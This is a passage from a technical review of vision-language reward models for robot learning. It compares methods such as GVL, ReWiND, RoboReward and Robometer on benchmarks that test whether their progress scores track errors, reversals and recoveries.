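The agent then learns a specific task from a hand-written dense reward that uses the simulator's exact state. Errors in the language score can give the agent bad habits to unlearn, but they can't make staying in a state that the score wrongly rates highly the best strategy for the final task.

The language score normally comes from R3M, a model trained on narrated first-person videos. R3M compares the current frame with the first frame and the instruction, and its training encouraged scores to increase over the course of a video. Its data therefore contained information about progress, but Adeniji and colleagues found that the scores of R3M, CLIP and a third model were very noisy during expert episodes and didn't rise smoothly.

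The CLIP version borrows its formula from ZeST, an earlier method. It multiplies the change in the image vector since the first frame by the difference between two text vectors, one for the instruction and one for its opposite, such as closing and opening a microwave. Within one episode, subtracting the first frame's vector shifts every reward by the same amount, so differences in reward depend only on how much better each frame fits the instruction than its opposite. This resembles goal-baseline regularization, with an opposite sentence in place of a neutral one. Agents that practiced with this score later learned to pick up a cup reasonably well, though R3M gave more consistent results.

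Agents that had practiced with LAMP learned faster than untrained agents on every final task, with three runs each. On some tasks they also did better than agents that had practiced on novelty alone, and on the others they did about equally well.

In one control experiment, Adeniji and colleagues replaced the practice instructions with snippets of Shakespeare. Without the novelty reward, these agents later learned to pick up a cup about as well as agents that had practiced with sensible instructions. Practice with a score can therefore help even if the score doesn't measure progress on a task. When practice included the novelty reward, the Shakespeare agents did much worse, so the content of the instructions seems to matter for directing exploration. But LAMP still needs a hand-written dense reward for the final task, which a reward from a sentence was supposed to replace.

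## Do newer reward models have the same weakness?

The repairs that changed the score itself mostly added progress information from outside CLIP, such as the order of frames in a successful attempt. Newer reward models get such information from their training or prompts. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) surveys 114 methods that use CLIP or a later model to judge robot behavior. It groups the methods by what each one judges, such as whether the task is done, how far along it is, or which of two attempts is better.

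A model built to answer one of these questions depends less on what people write in captions. It may still score a nearly finished scene as finished, keep the score high when the robot undoes its own work, or give a failed attempt a high score.

### Other sources of a progress signal

Generative Value Learning (GVL), a method from Ma and colleagues, uses a generative VLM to estimate what percentage of a task the robot has completed. GVL takes 30 frames from a video of the whole attempt and shuffles them. It gives the VLM the task description, the first frame as a reference point and the shuffled frames. The VLM writes a whole number from 0 to 100 for each shuffled frame in turn, so each estimate can depend on the earlier ones. GVL then puts the estimates back in the original order of the frames.

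VLMs tend to output rising numbers for any video, and shuffling the frames counters this. Suppose a VLM ignores the content of five frames and answers 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. These answers have a perfect rank correlation with time if the frames are shown in order, but a correlation of −0.3 if they are shown in the order 3, 5, 1, 4, 2. The VLM still has to be able to identify the first frame, because videos of a drawer opening and closing can contain the same set of frames.

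In this form GVL needs the complete video, so it can score an attempt afterwards but can't reward an agent at every step.

ReWiND (2025) trains its reward model to predict how far through a demonstration each frame is. If a demonstration has 100 frames, frame 60 gets a label of about 0.60. A model could predict such labels by counting frames, so ReWiND also trains on rewound videos. For example, a clip might play frames 1 to 60 and then run backward to frame 30, so its 90th and last frame is labeled 0.30. The model also gets position information only for the first frame, which makes counting harder.

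Rewinding is a poor imitation of most real mistakes. When a robot drops a cup, the cup falls, whereas a rewound video shows the gripper carrying it back. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) also argue in *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* that reversed videos can be physically implausible and may not resemble real errors and recoveries. Time is also an imperfect label for progress in successful attempts. If the demonstrator spends the first 70 of 100 frames reaching for a drawer handle, the drawer is labeled 0.70 while still shut. In their survey of progress models, Zhang and colleagues note that real progress often stalls during careful alignment and then jumps when the robot completes a step.

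RoboReward and Robometer (both 2026) also learn from failures. RoboReward is a VLM that grades an attempt from 1 to 5. Its training data include real failures, videos paired with the wrong instruction, and successful episodes cut short, which earn partial credit. Robometer uses one VLM to predict the progress at each frame, whether the task is done, and which of two attempts is better.

Comparisons make failed attempts easier to use for training. If a gripper slips off a drawer handle, it is easy to judge that attempt worse than one in which the drawer opened, even if it is hard to say whether the robot had completed 40% or 60% of the task. Robometer's training data contains more than a million attempts, including failed and clumsy ones, from 21 robot platforms.

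### Finished or nearly finished?

RoboValue, a benchmark by Liu and colleagues, includes several tests that a score based on typical end states should fail. Some of its 2,792 test recordings contain deliberate variations, such as a mistake the robot never corrects or a scene that looks the same before and after a completed step.

The table gives results for models that had no demonstration of the tasks. GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon are general-purpose VLMs. Flora is a robot evaluator that was trained on partial outcomes and failed actions. TOPReward's score is the probability that an existing VLM answers "true" when asked whether the task is complete.

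| Model | Success outscores failure at the end | Rank correlation, forward | Forward, then backward | Recurring scenes | Correct through error and recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 90% | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 33% |
| Flora | 90% | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 27% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 89% | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.52 | 28% |
| Robometer-4B | 81% | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.02 | 25% |
| TOPReward-32B | 60% | 0.94 | 0.25 | 0.91 | 16% |
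| RoboReward-8B | 31% | 0.83 | 0.43 | 0.82 | 3% |

The best models are much better at recognizing success than LIV was. RoboReward appears to do worse than guessing, but it has only five grades and the test counts ties as errors. For example, if a successful and a failed attempt both end with a grade of 4, that pair counts as an error.

RoboReward seems to do better than this on RRM-Bench-1K, Liang and colleagues' own benchmark. The benchmark has 1,117 videos of five kinds of real robots attempting 52 tasks. Learned policies controlled the robots, so nobody staged the failures. Among the 10% of attempts that RoboReward rated highest, the share that completed the task was about twice that in a random selection. Robometer and GPT-6.1 Sol did about as well. When attempts at the same task differed in how much the robot completed, GPT-6.1 Sol and Flora each gave their highest final score to the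 most complete attempt at least three-quarters of the time, while a random choice would be right less than half the time.

Some failures in RRM-Bench-1K look almost like successes. The robot presses a switch that doesn't flip, wipes with an empty gripper, or puts an object in the wrong place. Liang and colleagues checked how many of these attempts reached the median final score of completed attempts at the same task. Few did when scored by Flora, GPT-6.1 Sol or Robometer, but half or more did when scored by TOPReward.

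Even a model that recognizes success may not score it according to what the instruction required. Liu and colleagues kept the video of a successful attempt fixed and changed the object, the action, the placement or another requirement in the instruction. A model passed if its score rose more under the original instruction than under any of the four altered ones. Flora passed in 70% of the cases, GPT-6.1 Sol in 47% and Robometer in 29%, compared with 20% for ranking the five instructions at random. An agent trained on Robometer's score might therefore get a high reward for putting the wrong object in a drawer.

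### When the robot undoes its own work

A score that only measures elapsed time would get a perfect correlation in the forward test. On a video played forward and then backward, that score would get 1 for the first half and −1 for the second, an average of 0. TOPReward's drop from 0.94 to 0.25 suggests that it partly follows time. If its correlation in the forward half was still 0.94, its correlation in the backward half was about −0.4, so TOPReward's score tended to keep rising while the video showed the robot's work being undone.

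Robometer follows reversals well but fails when similar scenes recur. GPT-6.1 Sol and Flora did well on both tests. However, Liu and colleagues had prompted GPT-6.1 Sol to keep credit for completed steps and remove it when the robot undid them, which may partly explain its result.

Real mistakes are harder for reward models to score than reversed videos. RoboValue has groups of recordings that begin with the same error, after which the robot either carries on without correcting it, corrects it, or tries to correct it and fails. The score should fall during the error, and it should not rise if the robot just carries on. If the robot tries to correct the error, the score should rise during the attempt, then keep rising if the correction works and fall if it doesn't. A model gets credit for a recording only if its score moves in the right direction at every stage.

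A score that moved at random would be right for about 17% of the recordings. Robometer reached 25%, almost the same as LIV's 24%. The best model without demonstrations, RoboFAC, reached 34%, and the best model with one demonstration per task, Robo-Dopamine 2.0, reached 39%. Many models respond to an attempted correction but not to its result. TOPReward-32B raised its score during 73% of the unsuccessful corrections and lowered it after only 28% of them. An agent trained on such a score could earn reward for appearing to correct a mistake without fixing it.

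RRM-Bench-1K tests whether a score moves in the same direction as the robot's progress from one second to the next. People marked when the robot completed a step, failed or lost something it had achieved. In the table below, agreement on final results is a Kendall correlation within each task, and a fall is a moment when the robot's progress decreased.

| Score | Correlation with time on successful attempts | Agreement on final results | Falls detected | Predicted falls that were real |
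|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time only | 1.00 | 0 | 0% | – |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, frames in order | 0.90 | 0.70 | 24% | 74% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, frames in order | 0.89 | 0.60 | 20% | 69% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash with GVL | 0.79 | 0.27 | 42% | 17% |
| Flora | 0.92 | 0.57 | 47% | 17% |
| Robometer-4B | 0.83 | 0.47 | 26% | 18% |
| RoboReward-4B | 0.81 | 0.31 | 4% | 21% |

About one in ten of these changes is a fall, so a model that predicted falls at random would be right about 10% of the time. Flora and Robometer are only somewhat better. GPT-6.1 Sol is usually right when its score falls, but it misses three out of four falls.

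The two Gemini rows also compare frames in order with GVL's shuffled frames. With this newer VLM, frames in order gave better agreement on final results and far fewer false alarms, but GVL detected twice as many falls. The two methods also use different prompts, so shuffling may not explain the whole difference.

Models detect some kinds of setback more often than others. General-purpose VLMs detect a dropped object more often than a misplaced one, perhaps because a drop looks like a failure while a wrong placement looks like progress. Robometer's score fell in more than half of the cases where the robot lost something it had achieved, although it detected only about a quarter of all setbacks.

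### A benchmark with errors in every stage

The models tested above mostly had no examples of the tasks. Wang and colleagues instead trained models on the tasks themselves and included real errors in the training data. Their dataset, ReSTEP, covers 3,156 episodes, or about 15.7 hours, of a robot doing two warehouse jobs. The first job is to center a parcel, flip it to show the label, push it away and return to the starting pose. The second is to grasp a medicine bottle, show its code to a camera, put it in a basket and reset the arms.

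People marked the stages of each episode and the frames in which the robot made an error, such as closing its gripper on nothing. Wang and colleagues used these marks to compute a progress value for every frame. Progress rises at a steady rate within a stage, falls during an error, and then rises again toward the value at the end of the stage. It falls no faster than it was rising before the error. For example, if progress had reached 0.40 while rising by 0.002 per frame, an error of 50 frames would lower it to 0.30.

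This is better than treating every later frame as progress, but how much the value falls depends on how long the error lasts. Dropping a bottle might take 10 frames and lower the value by only 0.02, even if the robot has to start the stage again.

Wang and colleagues trained a model called REMORA on these values. It keeps a memory of earlier frames and predicts a probability for each of 201 progress levels. The separate levels help when a frame fits two stages. If a bottle in the gripper could mean progress of 0.3 or 0.6, an average would give 0.45, which matches neither. REMORA instead picks the likely level closest to its previous estimate.

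For comparison, they trained SARM, an earlier progress model that uses task stages, on the same values. On the bottle task, REMORA's average error was 0.033 and SARM's was 0.035, but SARM ordered the frames slightly better, with a rank correlation of 0.98 against 0.96. On the parcel task, REMORA's average error was 0.011 and SARM's was 0.018. REMORA's error on the bottle task rose to 0.060 when it used the median of its predicted distribution instead of the closest likely level.

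These numbers are weak evidence of how well the models handle errors. Only 25 of the 120 bottle episodes in the test and one of the 196 parcel episodes contain a mistake. Error frames make up about 3% of the annotated bottle frames, so a model could miss many errors and still have a low average. All the episodes also end in success, so ReSTEP can test whether a score follows a setback and recovery, but not whether it stays low when an attempt fails.

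### New shortcuts

A model trained on a progress signal can learn to track elapsed time instead of progress. In RRM-Bench-1K, a score based only on elapsed time had a higher correlation on successful attempts than any of the 27 evaluators. The evaluators do use the images, but many still rely on time. Liang and colleagues examined attempts in which progress fell at some point or the robot never finished. For nearly two-thirds of the evaluators, the score matched elapsed time better than actual progress in most of these attempts.

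Another shortcut is rewarding resemblance to a demonstration. Robo-Dopamine 2.0 compares the current scene with a demonstration of the task, and it ranked successful endings above failed ones in 86% to 87% of pairs. Yet it passed the test with altered instructions in only about 1% of cases, and in more than half of the comparisons, changing the instruction didn't change its score. Liu and colleagues suggest that the score depends largely on the demonstration and little on the instruction. This is similar to CLIP's suspected preference for typical end states, except that the typical state comes from a robot video instead of captioned photographs.

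A model could also learn to treat the robot's usual final pose as a sign of success. Both ReSTEP tasks end with the robot returning to rest, and every episode is successful, so nothing in the data would penalize this shortcut. None of these benchmarks isolates it. The attempts in which a robot makes the right motions without any effect come closest, but they don't separate the final pose from the rest of the movement. A direct test would show the robot in its usual final pose next to a drawer that is still shut.

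Models also tend to report progress when the task isn't visible. Some camera views in RRM-Bench-1K hide everything relevant, yet most evaluators that compared two frames from such a view reported progress. None of them could report that the view was insufficient.

### Larger models or more failures?

In 2023, Rocamonde and colleagues expected VLM rewards to improve as VLMs did, and only the largest CLIP model worked in their kneeling experiment. The RoboValue results also support that expectation. GPT-6.1 Sol orders the frames of successful attempts almost perfectly, while LIV's order was close to random. In RRM-Bench-1K, GPT-6.1 Sol detects falls with a better balance of misses and false alarms than any of the specialized robot models.

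Differences within one family of general-purpose models support the same conclusion. With frames in order, Claude Opus 5.5 detected 24% of the falls, and 70% of the falls it predicted were real, while Claude Haiku 5.5, the smaller model in the family, detected 8%, and 32% of the falls it predicted were real. However, the models may differ in more than size.

Where model sizes are known, the pattern is less clear. RynnValue, which estimates the time left until completion, hardly improved at following reversals when it grew from 4 to 8 billion parameters, and it became worse at telling instructions apart. TOPReward adds no training of its own. Increasing its VLM from 8 to 32 billion parameters raised the correlation in recurring scenes from 0.39 to 0.91, but lowered it from 0.39 to 0.25 when the video ran backward. Both changes could mean that the larger model followed time more closely. On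 a different type of robot, though, the larger model handled reversals better (0.54 against 0.43).

Liang and colleagues conclude that scale alone doesn't close the gaps. They base this on comparisons between larger and smaller versions of the same models, but the specialized series in their benchmark stop at 8 billion parameters, so the comparisons can't rule out larger gains from much larger models.

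In *Position*, Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) argue that reward models need to train on recordings of failed, clumsy and even dangerous behavior. Such recordings are expensive to collect, and researchers often filter them out of their datasets. The paper found that three leading reward models gave too much reward to unsafe actions, poor execution and shortcuts that only looked like success. Adding a modest amount of real bad behavior to the training data brought the scores closer to human preferences and reduced false positives. Kamath and colleagues made a similar argument about captions.

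Comparing Robometer-4B with RoboReward-4B supports this view, since both build on the same 4-billion-parameter VLM. When videos ran forward and backward, Robometer's correlation was 0.89 and RoboReward's was 0.44. Training clearly matters at a fixed size, but both models learned from failures, and they differ in their outputs and inputs as well as their data. The comparison is therefore better evidence of how a model learns from failures than of whether it needs them.

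Reward models trained on failures can also have this weakness. VLAC-Cut was trained on attempts with failures, setbacks and recoveries, and it balanced detecting falls against avoiding false alarms better than the other specialized single-camera models. But it detected only 27% of falls, and about half of the failures that resembled successes received scores typical of completed attempts.

The two positions are hard to separate with these results, because a newer general-purpose VLM usually differs from an older one in its training data as well as its size. If GPT-6.1 Sol was trained on many videos of mistakes, its success would support both. A fair test would be to train models of several sizes on the same number of robot videos and vary only the share of failed attempts. If the larger models learned to lower their scores after a mistake without any failures in their training videos, the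 expectation from 2023 would be right. If they improved only when the share of failures increased, the lack of failure data would be the more important cause.
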